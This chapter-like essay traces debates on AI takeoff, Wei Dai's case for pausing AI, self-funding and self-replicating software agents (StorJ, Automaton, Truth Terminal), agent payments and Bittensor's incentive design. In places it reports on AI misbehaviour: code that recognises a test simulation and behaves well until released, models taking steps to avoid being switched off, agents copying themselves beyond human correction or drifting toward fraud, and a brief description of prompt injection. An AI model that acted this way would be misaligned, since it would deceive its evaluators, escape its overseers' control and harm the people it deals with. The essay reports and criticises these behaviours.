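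Hanson's case for a world of many powers rested on trade and leaks, and hardly at all on slow progress. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% better. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times better, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times better. At Hanson's own growth rates, even a short lead would be overwhelming unless rivals could buy or copy what the leader had learned.

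The close race between AI companies in 2026 supports Hanson's view of competition. Capable AI arrived before uploads, which supports Yudkowsky's view of how machine intelligence would be reached. Neither development shows what will happen once machines do most of the research. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and still disagreed, though both thought people should arrange to have their bodies frozen after death.

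### Szabo's case for specialized machines

Szabo took the market view further than Hanson. In a 2011 blog essay he called the singularity "basically a religious idea" and doubted that general intelligence existed. He argued that computers had taken over mental work one piece at a time, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each piece had its own burst of growth, which physical limits would eventually end. He expected countless kinds of software, each very good at a single task and useless for any other. A general machine would lose to them in the market, just as someone who builds a whole car alone loses to a factory.

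He added an argument from the theory of computation in the discussion below the essay. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly general learner. It considers every program that might explain its observations, which no computer can do. Even in a version with a time limit, the number of candidate programs doubles with each extra bit of length, reaching about 10³⁰ at 100 bits. A specialized learner designed for a particular sort of answer can skip nearly all of them.

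One commenter replied that a general AI would only have to earn more than it cost to run, not beat every specialist. The commenter argued that humans are slow generalists, yet they make good use of computers whose inner workings they barely understand. Szabo answered that humans are themselves bundles of special-purpose techniques.

His mathematics applies to a learner that starts with no knowledge, but the general models of the 2020s were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Szabo had thought this impossible in practice, because a source such as Wikipedia meant almost nothing to a computer. These models now write software, translate and draft contracts, and they have replaced many specialized programs. They also use specialized programs such as search engines and calculators, much as the commenter said people do.

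Timothy May joined the same discussion and explained the economic doubt he had mentioned in passing in 1994. He argued that chips improved only because customers paid for each new generation of factories. A factory had cost under $20 million around 1970 and now cost more than $5 billion, and May could not see where the demand to pay for the next ones would come from, since even the makers of game consoles had stopped asking for much faster chips. He thought software was even further behind, and doubted that AI would design better AI within 30 years. He granted that the consequences might be bad, but said that devoting one's life to them already was like founding a "Steam Age Institute" in 1800. AI later provided the demand for new chips, and by 2026, halfway through May's 30 years, companies were using AI models to help build their successors.

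### Tiny chances of huge outcomes

Another reader told Szabo that an unfriendly AI would be so terrible that even people who thought it very unlikely should worry. Szabo replied that anyone can invent endless disasters that physics allows, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants money to prevent one. More had assigned the burden of proof in a similar way in his Proactionary Principle.

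In 2012 Szabo expanded this reply into an essay on "Pascal's scams", his name for movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. Blaise Pascal had argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward was reason enough to believe in God. Szabo's example used a finite reward. A 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion seems worth spending nearly $1 million of effort on, but a one in a billion chance of the same prize is worth only a dollar. In a passage that *Probability* (2013) reposted, Szabo argued that when the evidence is poor, nobody can tell these two cases apart. New evidence might raise or lower the estimate by a large factor, and he thought a decrease more likely because of human imagination and bias.

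Szabo's conclusion depends on that last point. If new evidence is equally likely to multiply or divide a 1 in 1,000 estimate by ten, the average of the two results is about 1 in 200, so this uncertainty makes the gamble more attractive. The average stays at 1 in 1,000 only if a tenfold fall is ten times as likely as a tenfold rise. Szabo may be right that hope and fear inflate such estimates, but he would need to show that they do so for AI in particular.

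In *Beware Pascal's Scams*, a discussion on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded in 2009, one participant called the essay a terrible misrepresentation, writing that the Singularity Institute had rejected such reasoning and considered the danger quite probable. A critic answered that even if the danger was probable, a donation would do good only if the institute could reduce it and nobody else would have done so. The critic thought both conditions very unlikely to hold. Someone else pointed out that physicists know enough to rule out perpetual motion, while nobody knew enough to rule out making AI friendly. That is a fair answer to the charge that the work was hopeless, but it gives no reason to think the institute would succeed.

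Finney had already applied the reasoning Szabo warned against to Bitcoin. In January 2009, a few days after Nakamoto released the software, he told the cryptography list that if Bitcoin became the world's main means of payment, each coin might be worth $10 million. A coin then cost a few cents of computing time, so the payoff was about 100 million to one, and he asked whether the odds against success were really that long. Bitcoin never became the main means of payment, but a coin sold for over $100,000 in 2025. Finney's bet cost almost nothing, and he could soon follow its progress through the market price, whereas people who give money or a career to AI safety risk more and get no such early feedback.

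On *Overcoming Bias* Finney also defended "philosophical majoritarianism", the view that on most disputed questions people should adopt the average opinion instead of trusting their own. That rule is hard to reconcile with either Yudkowsky's confidence or Szabo's. Finney learned in 2009 that he had ALS, and he died in August 2014. Alcor, the cryonics organization that Max More then ran, froze Finney's body.

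### Security or Friendliness

The falling wages Hanson had described also came up in the 2011 discussion. A reader feared that once machines could do everything, people would become as unneeded as horses. Szabo answered that horses had owned nothing, whereas people would own the machines and live on the dividends, like heirs with trust funds. Those without shares could earn some by entertaining the rest or polishing their nails. But he saw that this assumed owners would keep control of their machines, and some were already losing control to malicious software. He concluded that the only questions worth asking about AI were about computer security. If programs could be made as secure as a well-encrypted message, an attacker's intelligence and goals would not matter.

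In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (July 2012), Dai discussed this claim. He had once believed something similar, which was partly why he wrote Crypto++, but he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was that attackers have the advantage in every kind of security except cryptography. Szabo had cited a 2004 report on making Windows XP safe from viruses, but eight years later malicious software still got past the newest systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which exist to provide security, had contained serious flaws. Dai himself had published an attack on SSH2, a protocol for secure remote login, in 2002. Two years after his post, researchers found the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, which let attackers read passwords and secret keys from the memory of hundreds of thousands of servers.

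The second, more fundamental reason is that a full solution to security would also have to solve most of Friendliness, because nobody can tell whether an attacker has subverted a mind without knowing what that mind was supposed to want. Dai imagined living in an impregnable fortress while an unfriendly AI sends in a philosophical argument that is wrong but completely convincing. If he gives up his own goals for the AI's, his property rights are intact but worthless. The AI might also subvert one of his robot servants, so that it serves the AI while believing that it still serves him. AI assistants now face a simple version of the attack on the servant, called prompt injection, in which text hidden in an email or web page contains instructions that did not come from the user.

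Dai called Friendly AI "an offensive approach to the problem of security", since it would protect people by taking over the world. Szabo replied that society already had an offensive approach in law. He said millions of people had developed it over more than a thousand years and tested it daily on others with different values, and he did not think a philosophy invented from scratch could compete. He would discuss a computer's goals only where an actual program had them. He suggested more work on postconditions, which state what must be true when a program finishes, so that other software could ignore the output of any program that failed to meet them.

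Szabo was applying Hayek's case for evolved rules to machines. A lawyer on the forum was unconvinced, writing that police officers often care little about the law's finer principles, and that legislators are a back door because they can overturn almost any rule judges have made. Law also relies on the state being stronger than those it punishes, and the state may not be stronger than a superintelligence. Postconditions work well when a programmer can specify the result exactly, as with a sorted list. Nobody knows how to write one for "has not harmed its owner's interests", so the method leads back to Dai's second reason.

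Another commenter noted that someone might break into a Friendly AI. Dai thought such a machine could protect itself physically by taking over the world and could find ordinary bugs in its hardware and software, but that mistakes in its values would be much harder to find. Cryptographers still made errors in their proofs after decades of practice, and he expected a proof that an AI was friendly to be harder than any of theirs. He therefore wanted nobody to try building one until the builders had become more intelligent than humans are now.

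### Dai's case for delay

Dai now describes himself as the first person to argue that AI should be paused because making it safe is too hard technically. He dates the argument to a post on SL4 in 2004 and another on LessWrong in 2011. The first is probably "SIAI's direction", which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists under 23 October 2004. Joy had called for a halt in 2000, but mainly because he thought no shield against the new technologies could be ready in time or be safe itself.

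The 2011 post *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* starts from an assumption Yudkowsky shared, that humanity will eventually need at least one friendly superintelligence because otherwise an unfriendly one will arise or civilization will collapse. Dai then argued that there must be a level of intelligence below which people have practically no chance of building a friendly one. Humans seemed barely clever enough to build an unfriendly one, and he thought it would be a surprising coincidence if both tasks required the same level. He pictured the risk of an accident as an upside-down U, rising and then falling as ability increases. People of low ability cannot build a superintelligence at all, and people of very high ability can see the dangers and avoid them. He thought humanity was in between, where the risk is greatest.

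He wanted to raise human intelligence first. He suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and thought drugs, surgery or uploading might also help. Meanwhile, he wanted people to try to hold back all significant AI projects. He mentioned this only in a parenthesis in the post, but the plan cannot work without it. A child conceived through such a programme in 2012 would have been about 14 in 2026.

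Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in an earlier paper, which Dai quoted in the discussion. Yudkowsky reasoned that if AI is much harder than improving human intelligence, working on Friendly AI does no harm, because the enhanced humans will arrive first. If AI is easier, waiting could be fatal. Holding back would help only in a narrow range of cases. Dai replied that this range might be the most likely one. If an unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancing people and a friendly AI is much harder, he argued, trying to build a friendly one uses up effort and brings the unfriendly one closer.

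Others in the discussion doubted that smarter people would come soon enough, or that they would choose to reduce the risk. The reply to the first objection was that Friendly AI would probably be late too, since it has to be at least as hard to build as the unfriendly kind, and that trying to build it would encourage rivals, leak ideas to them and make it awkward to campaign against AI. The second objection is harder to answer. The post assumed that very intelligent people would recognize the danger, but people can recognize it and still rush to build AI for money or fame, or because they fear someone worse will build it first.

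In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, a post of August 2012, Dai wondered whether his doubts about Friendly AI repeated an earlier pattern. He recalled that he had been enthusiastic about cypherpunk ideas but gave them up once he had invented some of the key technology and seen how it would have to work. Dai, who had been financially independent throughout, has since suggested that few others called for a pause because they would have had to doubt more than two dozen proposed ways of making AI safe, and it was easier to build a career on believing in one of them.

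By 2026 he had also lost much of his faith in raising intelligence. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, objected that supporters of a pause do not say what it is for. If the purpose is to make AI safe, he argued, the deeper problem is that "humans aren't safe" either, whether as builders of powerful AI, as its overseers or as the model for its values. He argued that people have no moral theory that works, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and do not notice how bad they are. They also care a great deal about status and are easy to manipulate with flattery or clever arguments. He cited the early Singularity Institute and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, as examples of people overrating their competence. He thought neither AI assistance nor greater intelligence would easily cure these faults.

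Dai's remaining hope is that people have slowly become better at morals and philosophy, for reasons nobody understands, and will keep improving unless a person or machine gains the power to end that progress for good. He did not explain how to keep everyone from building powerful AI for as long as that improvement might take. An authority strong enough to prevent everyone from building it could also end the progress he wants to protect.

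## Software that owns money, 2011 to 2026

The British computer scientist Adam Back described how a program might earn money to pay for its own computing in *autonomous agents*, a 1998 message to the Cypherpunks list. Computer owners would sell processor time, disk space and bandwidth, and anyone could release a program onto their machines as long as it paid. A program that ran a remailer could send its profits to its creator or spend them on spreading to more machines. Back also noted that a program could use the same market to break into other machines and send stolen documents to its operator. He asked whether his readers would allow such a program on their own systems.

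The scheme applied agoric computing to strangers' computers but lacked a suitable currency. Banks open accounts for people and companies, not for programs. Bitcoin removed that obstacle in 2009, because whoever holds a private key controls the coins, and a program can store a key.

### A program that pays its own rent

Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* credits a forum member called julz with first describing a Bitcoin-using agent in 2011. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, worked out an example in the same discussion. Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, described a file storage service that would run itself:

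1. A customer sends a file and enough bitcoin for 24 hours of storage and one download. Each further day and each byte downloaded reduces the customer's balance. If the balance stays negative too long, StorJ deletes the file.
2. StorJ rents its server from a hosting company that accepts bitcoin, and pays out of its income.
3. Once it has saved enough, it rents another server and installs a copy of itself there.
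4. StorJ is not clever enough to find new hosting companies, so it buys that knowledge from people. Someone offers a script for installing it on a new service, and puts up more than the cost of starting the new copy.
5. The parent tests the copy, sends it customers and takes a share of its profits. If the copy stops paying or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the money. If the copy does well, the investor gets the money back with interest and the copy becomes independent.

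A copy loses its server if it cannot pay the rent. Suppose a copy earns $25 a month, pays $20 in rent and needs $30 to start another. It can reproduce every six months, and if all its descendants did equally well, there would be about a thousand after five years. But they would all sell the same storage, so the price would fall until most of them barely covered their rent, as Hanson had predicted for copied lawyers. The copies with the lowest costs would survive, including any that saved money by cheating customers.

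Maxwell wanted StorJ to accept new code from people as well, so that it could evolve. It would first test the code in a simulation, with accounts that the code could not alter. He admitted that the code might recognize the simulation and behave well until its release. People testing AI models ran into this problem in the 2020s. He thought StorJ would be the first "digital lifeform deserving of the name", and wanted it to deal with people as a peer. The essay has no procedure for stopping a profitable copy that does harm.

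Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, presented the idea at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013. Duivestein (2014) reported in *The Future of Money* that Hearn described machines with their own bitcoin wallets as a new kind of economic agent. His best-known example was a driverless taxi that owns itself. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, he proposed programming such cars to make only a little profit, so that rides would cost less than a corporation would charge. Successful cars would have "babies". Hearn offered this as a thought experiment and was not building it.

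Two years later, in a talk called *Fight for the right to be ruled by machines* (2015), he imagined politics deteriorating over fifty years until some people trusted only computers to control aircraft, mobile networks and legal systems. Like Yudkowsky's case for the Sysop, but on a smaller scale, his argument rested on the belief that a well-designed machine would not abuse power as people do. Other libertarians were relaxed about the risks. According to Reason's *Jerry Brito on the Coming Robotic World*, Brito thought Bitcoin had made the plot of Daniel Suarez's 2006 novel *Daemon* conceivable. In the novel, a program outlives its rich creator and spends the creator's money, partly on hiring killers.

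### Where Buterin put artificial intelligence

In 2013 Vitalik Buterin, a young programmer who wrote about Bitcoin, proposed Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record like Bitcoin's) that runs programs as well as recording payments. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold funds and pay them out by their own rules. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Buterin (2014) sorted organizations by whether humans or software make the decisions, at the centre, and whether humans or software do the work, at the edges.

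| | Humans at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation at the centre** | Decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) | AI |
| **Humans at the centre** | Ordinary organization | Robots |

In Buterin's scheme, a DAO is run by software but needs people to do what software cannot, while an AI needs nobody. He thought that simple autonomous agents already existed in the form of computer viruses. A more benign example was a cloud computing service, much like StorJ, that rents servers and copies itself. Better versions would learn to find any hosting company, then to upgrade their own software, then to enter new industries, and the last step would be full AI. He expected such agents to be very hard to build, because a dishonest host could find the service's copies and replace them with ones that cheat.

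A DAO is harder to tell from an organization that people run with software, because whoever controls a program's information also controls its decisions. Buterin proposed distinguishing them by how members regard collusion. A majority that bands together to force a result is exploiting a flaw in a DAO, whereas in an ordinary democracy a majority is supposed to get its way. He thought Bitcoin mostly passed this test, but not always. In 2013 a software fault split Bitcoin's record in two, and the operators of the big mining pools agreed in a chat room to abandon one version, which users accepted as legitimate.

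Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. His paper *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence* (2014) was more hopeful. He thought smart contracts would benefit from AI's knowledge of the world, since an AI could confirm that goods had arrived before a contract paid for them. Smart contracts, in turn, might help make AI systems obey legal and safety rules. Slides on his website from that October, *Ethereum smart contracts* (2014), describe a Bitcoin address that releases money only when enough of its keyholders sign, which could serve this purpose. If a payment needed two of three keys and an AI held one, the AI could propose payments but not make them alone. But this protects only the money at that address. An AI could spend coins it earned under its own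 key without a second signature, and Omohundro's 2008 argument suggests it would have a reason to seek such coins.

### The DAO

In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), Ralph Merkle, who had helped invent public-key cryptography in the 1970s, proposed putting software at the centre of government. He called Bitcoin the first example of a new form of life, because it pays people to keep it running, and modelled his proposed state on it. Each citizen would rate their own welfare from 0 to 1 every year, and the average would be the country's score. A betting market would forecast the score with and without each proposed law. The law would pass if the forecast was higher with it, for example 0.71 with a new tax and 0.70 without.

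The method came from Hanson, who calls it futarchy. People would still supply both the values and the predictions, so in Buterin's terms this is a DAO and not an AI. But anyone who could shift people's ratings of their lives or the market's predictions could govern. A capable AI might do so by influencing how people rate their lives, or by trading better than every human in the market.

Merkle wrote the essay in the spring of 2016, while The DAO, a much simpler experiment, was raising money. It was an investment fund without managers, built on Ethereum. Its members would vote on proposals and its contract would pay the winners. In about four weeks it collected some 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth around $150 million. On 17 June an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million at the time.

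The attacker used a feature that let dissatisfied members leave with their share of the money. The code carried out the request in this order:

1. Move the member's share into a new fund.
2. Send the member any reward owed.
3. Set the member's balance to zero.

Sending ether to a program makes that program run. The second step therefore ran the attacker's program, which submitted another request to leave. The DAO had not yet reached the third step, so it still found the old balance and moved the share a second time. A member with 100 ether who went through this loop 20 times would leave with 2,000.

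The contract did what its code specified. The DAO's published terms gave the code priority over any description of it, and someone, supposedly the attacker, argued in an anonymous note that the transfer of ether was therefore legitimate. Szabo's postconditions would have prevented the loss. The rule that nobody may withdraw more than their balance is easy to write, but the programmers left it out because they had not seen how anyone could break it.

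People could still intervene, because the code kept the attacker's ether in the new fund for several weeks. Meanwhile, a group of programmers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. Ethereum's developers then wrote a new version of the software that transferred the stolen ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted this version on 20 July. A minority thought nobody should be able to overrule a contract and kept running the old version. Their network is now called Ethereum Classic, and the attacker kept the coins on it.

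Ethereum had acted as an organization run by people, by Buterin's test, because most of its users treated a deliberate joint intervention as legitimate. Buterin supported the intervention. It worked because everyone could see the money, the attacker could not move it, and people who wanted it back ran most of the computers. An attacker who could spend the ether the same day would have been much harder to stop.

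### Chatbots with fortunes

In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, set up a chatbot called Truth Terminal on the social network X. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October a stranger created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by subjects the chatbot kept posting about. Truth Terminal promoted it, and GOAT's total value briefly passed $1 billion. Admirers gave the chatbot some of the coins, and newspapers called it the first AI millionaire.

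In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot that managed a wallet and a social media account, but Ayrey approved its posts before they went out. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) found no public wallet address that would let an outsider check who carried out Truth Terminal's trades. Most of the money it attracted came from people betting that a coin would become popular.

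Hundreds of imitators followed. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent investment agents and found that only three traded with pooled money. Even where a wallet was public, the blockchain recorded its transactions but not whether a program or a person had ordered them. The team behind ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building such agents, said that large language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Yu and colleagues also traced the 925,323 people who held the coins of 11 agents. Together these holders lost $191.7 million, while the top 1% of wallets took 81.4% of all the gains. Two of the three researchers worked for Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, so they had no obvious reason to make the field look bad.

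Another experiment, Spore.fun, came closer to StorJ. Its agents had to earn money and reproduce or face extinction, according to a paper quoted in the forum post *ode to tunnel vision*. They ran in sealed sections of a processor that can certify their code, the approach Finney had used for his digital money in 2004. Qu and colleagues point out that most such agents depend on one source of income, usually issuing joke coins. StorJ was supposed to earn fees from storage customers.

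### Automaton and the objection to it

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". The design, described in Conway Research's *Automaton*, is essentially StorJ with a language model making the decisions. Each agent creates a wallet and looks for paid work. When its balance runs low it switches to a cheaper model, and at zero it stops. A successful agent rents another computer, puts money in a new wallet and writes instructions for its "child". An agent can also rewrite most of its own code, but not its "constitution", whose first law forbids harming people even if the agent must shut down as a result. Preventing changes to the constitution does not ensure that the model follows it.

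Buterin replied on 19 February. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reproduces the opening: "Bro, this is wrong." He objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, meaning how long an AI acts before people see the results and correct it. He thought this only produced useless output for now, but would maximize the risk of an irreversible disaster once AI became dangerous. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports his other main objection, that an agent running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic was not sovereign. He added that AI would advance quickly whatever anyone did, so people should work on its direction instead of its speed. He had argued this since 2023 under the name of defensive acceleration.

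In 2014 he had used a self-copying service as his example of a benign agent. That service could only rent servers and sell computing, whereas Automaton contained a general model that could write code and persuade people. His two objections of 2026 also conflict, because running Automaton on a model that its owner had downloaded would make it more sovereign but leave no company able to cut it off.

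According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen answered that developing such agents in the open is safer than leaving others to do it in secret. Others defended the experiment itself. Nader Dabit, a software developer quoted in Nancy's *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (2026), wanted more wild experiments and would let the bad ideas die. An investor named Wei Dai, who is not the inventor of b-money, called it futile to tell people what not to build and preferred to shape the platforms agents run on. David Christopher took a middle position in Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*. He wanted tests in controlled settings and worried about making survival the goal when models already take steps to avoid being switched off.

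Openness helps outsiders find faults, but it also lets anyone run a copy without the constitution. Dabit's argument works for agents that fail by losing money, but not for agents that make money by fraud. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may drift toward fraud because crime can be more profitable.

It is doubtful that any Automaton supported itself. More than 18,000 agents had registered within days, according to Nancy. But Wen was buying their server credits, $1,000 at a time, and the credits ran out within minutes. He had maxed out his credit cards. He was vague about which agents were earning anything, saying that those with a profitable method would keep it secret. A coin named after the project briefly reached a total value of $11 million, so speculators again supplied money that the agents had not earned from customers.

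### How much agents buy and sell

By 2026 agents had a convenient way to pay through x402, a standard from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A website answers a request with a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and receives the data without a human having to fill in a form. The payments can be tiny, whereas a typical card payment in the United States carries a fixed fee of about 30 cents. *The Agent Economy* (2026) predicted that such tools would produce "genuinely autonomous agents capable of self-maintenance and scaling".

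*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, over 280 days to June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. About 21% of the payments went back to the payer or around a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Some of these clusters might be a company's legitimate internal accounts, but payments within them are not evidence of outside customers. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name, and at most $20.3 million was independent trade. Anyone could have generated all the payments for about $356,000 in network fees, which the firms that relay the payments cover.

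*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 11.64 million payments in 30 days that summer, worth $639,049, with about five sellers for every buyer. It also counted 386,665 registered agent identities. Many such registrations may be empty, since *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found valid registration files for only 29.3% of agents on Ethereum and 26.9% on Base, though for 83.3% on a third network.

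None of these figures measures how many agents act for themselves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets a program pay without a person's approval, but whoever runs the program's server can still switch the program off. With the wallets that the internet company Cloudflare announced in August 2026, a person funds the main account and gives the agent a second wallet with a limit. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026), gave the example of a $10 limit, which would be the most the agent could lose.

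### What independence would take

Qu and colleagues set two conditions for an agent that could keep running after its owner loses interest. Its expected income must cover the cost of its models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It must also start new copies faster than people shut the old ones down. If people remove 10% of the copies a day, the population doubles in about five weeks when new copies appear at 12% a day, but dies out when they appear at 8%.

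The first condition is getting easier to meet. On the Remote Labor Index, a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects, the best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. The index does not measure whether an agent can find customers or pass identity checks.

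Qu and colleagues argue that companies and governments can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out, partly because nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet. That is true of a wallet that holds bitcoin, but the x402 payments on Base use the stablecoin USDC, and its issuer, Circle, can freeze the coins at any address. An agent that relies on USDC and on a leading company's model therefore depends on two firms that could stop it. It could avoid depending on either by holding bitcoin and running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but its model would be somewhat weaker and it would have fewer places to spend its money.

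## Networks that pay people to build AI together, 2017 to 2026

An AI agent that pays its own bills usually still runs on a model rented from one of a few companies. Decentralized AI is an attempt to end that dependence. Many independent parties train and run the models, and a network often pays them in its own cryptocurrency. Supporters believe that no company or state should own superintelligence. They have been building such networks since 2017, and in March 2026 one group published a language model with 72 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. About twenty participants at a time had trained it over the internet. The networks remain far behind the leading AI companies, and a few people still hold much of the control that the networks were meant to spread out.

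### Goertzel's marketplace

Ben Goertzel, who had criticized the extropians for their lack of compassion, co-founded SingularityNET in 2017. He thought a few large companies were gathering the data, models and engineers that AI needs. Small firms could not use the results, and independent programmers who published their code had no good way to earn from it. On SingularityNET, anyone could sell an AI service for tokens, and one service could buy help from another. Miller and Drexler had imagined a similar market of programs in 1988. Goertzel hoped general intelligence would eventually emerge from this trade. He also thought an AI's early work would shape its character, and that selling, spying and killing would shape it badly.

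VentureBeat's *SingularityNET CEO says we need to democratize AI to survive it* reports that investors wanted far more of the tokens than were available. But the most capable models of 2026 came from enormous training runs at single companies, not from trade among small programs. Goertzel has continued with other designs. UX Magazine's *Ben Goertzel on the Decentralization of AI* describes his work on Hyperon, a system meant to lead to general AI, and on a blockchain called ASI Chain.

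In March 2024 SingularityNET entered the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with Fetch.ai, which makes software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a market for data. The three planned to merge their tokens into one and offer an alternative to the big technology companies. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025, and the former partners argued in public about its tokens.

Toon (2026) reported in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* that a thief then robbed several of the Alliance's projects over one weekend in September 2026. The thief used the projects' own signing keys to attack their bridges, the programs that move tokens from one blockchain to another. The thief took 8.7 million genuine Fetch.ai tokens from one bridge, which sold for about $1.2 million. The thief also created 900 million SingularityNET tokens and hundreds of millions each of three others,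 then sold as many as the market would take, getting $30 for half a billion of one kind. Investigators warned that the projects had not replaced most of the keys. The theft had nothing to do with AI, but it showed that stealing a few keys was enough to create tokens for several supposedly separate projects.

### How Bittensor turns scores into money

Bittensor, which launched in 2021, became the largest decentralized AI project by market value. Its coin, TAO, has the same 21 million supply limit as Bitcoin. A quick calculation can verify a Bitcoin miner's answer but can't prove that a chatbot's answer is good, so Bittensor pays some participants to judge the others.

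The work takes place in separate contests called subnets, for tasks such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 of them in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants, and put the total value of TAO at $3.4 billion. "Miners" do the task and "validators" score the miners. Miners get 41% of the new coins a subnet receives, validators get 41% and the subnet's owner gets 18%.

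Validators have to stake TAO, which means locking it up, and other holders can lend them more. A validator with more stake has more say. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe how the network combines the scores:

1. After every 360 blocks, or roughly 72 minutes, it collects each validator's scores.
2. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level.
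3. It averages the remaining scores, weighted by stake, and pays the miners in proportion.
4. A validator acquires a "bond", a claim on part of the validators' money, in each miner it rates well. Bonds in successful miners pay more. Scores above the agreed level earn no extra bond.

Suppose validators A, B and C hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake. Mia is a good miner and Ned is a poor one. A and B give Mia 80 points and Ned 20. C secretly owns Ned's computer and gives Ned 100 and Mia nothing. Nobody else supports a score of 100, so the network cuts it to 20. If the subnet has 100 coins to share, and leaving out the smoothing of bonds over time, the payments are:

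| Recipient | If C scores honestly | If C favours Ned |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 32.80 | 30.75 |
| Ned | 8.20 | 10.25 |
| Validator A | 16.40 | 20.50 |
| Validator B | 14.35 | 17.94 |
| Validator C | 10.25 | 2.56 |
| Subnet owner | 18.00 | 18.00 |

Ned gains about two coins, because C's zero still lowers Mia's average. But C loses nearly eight, because C has no bond in the miner who earns most of the money. The cheating reduces their combined total from 18.45 coins to 12.81.

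If C held 55% of the stake, C's scores would set the agreed level. The network would cut Mia's scores of 80 to zero, and Ned would receive everything the miners earn. The rule therefore works only while honest validators hold at least half the stake.

Bittensor also rewards validators more directly for agreement than for accuracy. A validator that copied another's scores would earn the same return on its stake without testing anyone. Bittensor lets subnets keep scores secret for a while so that copies are out of date, but a validator that notices something the majority has missed still loses money, at least until the others agree.

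### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun studied daily records of 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and collected about 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets could together have outvoted everyone else.

Some of this concentration is harmless, because most wallets belonged to miners, who have less need for a large stake than validators do. But even among validators, the richest 1% held about two thirds of the stake in the median subnet. Some of those coins probably belong to people who have lent them to validators, so ownership may be less concentrated than the stakes are. The power to score is still concentrated, because validators decide how to use the stake they are lent.

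The pay also followed wealth more closely than quality. The correlation between miners' rewards and their stakes was typically between 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between their rewards and how far validators trusted their work was only 0.1 to 0.3, though trust is an imperfect measure of quality because it comes from the same validators.

Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, and so have a commercial interest in finding fault with Bittensor. Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new coins between subnets. They found that larger and older subnets were less concentrated, which somewhat supports the hope that power spreads out as a network grows. They proposed ignoring any stake above a cap, set so that 88% of wallets would fall below it. A rich holder could get round this by splitting coins among several wallets,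 unless the network knew who owned each one.

### Training over ordinary internet links

Training a language model means showing it text, calculating a small change to every parameter, and repeating this hundreds of thousands of times. In a datacentre, thousands of chips share the work and combine their changes several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Ordinary internet links are much too slow for that. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second.

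In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a way around this. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone on different text for perhaps 500 steps. The sites then share their total changes, average them, and start again from the result. Exchanging once every 500 steps cuts the average time spent on exchanges to about a third of a second per step.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that having each site train its copy of the model alone for 500 steps does only slight damage to the model. Adding sites does more damage, because the copies drift apart and their changes partly cancel out. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a datacentre to get the same result.

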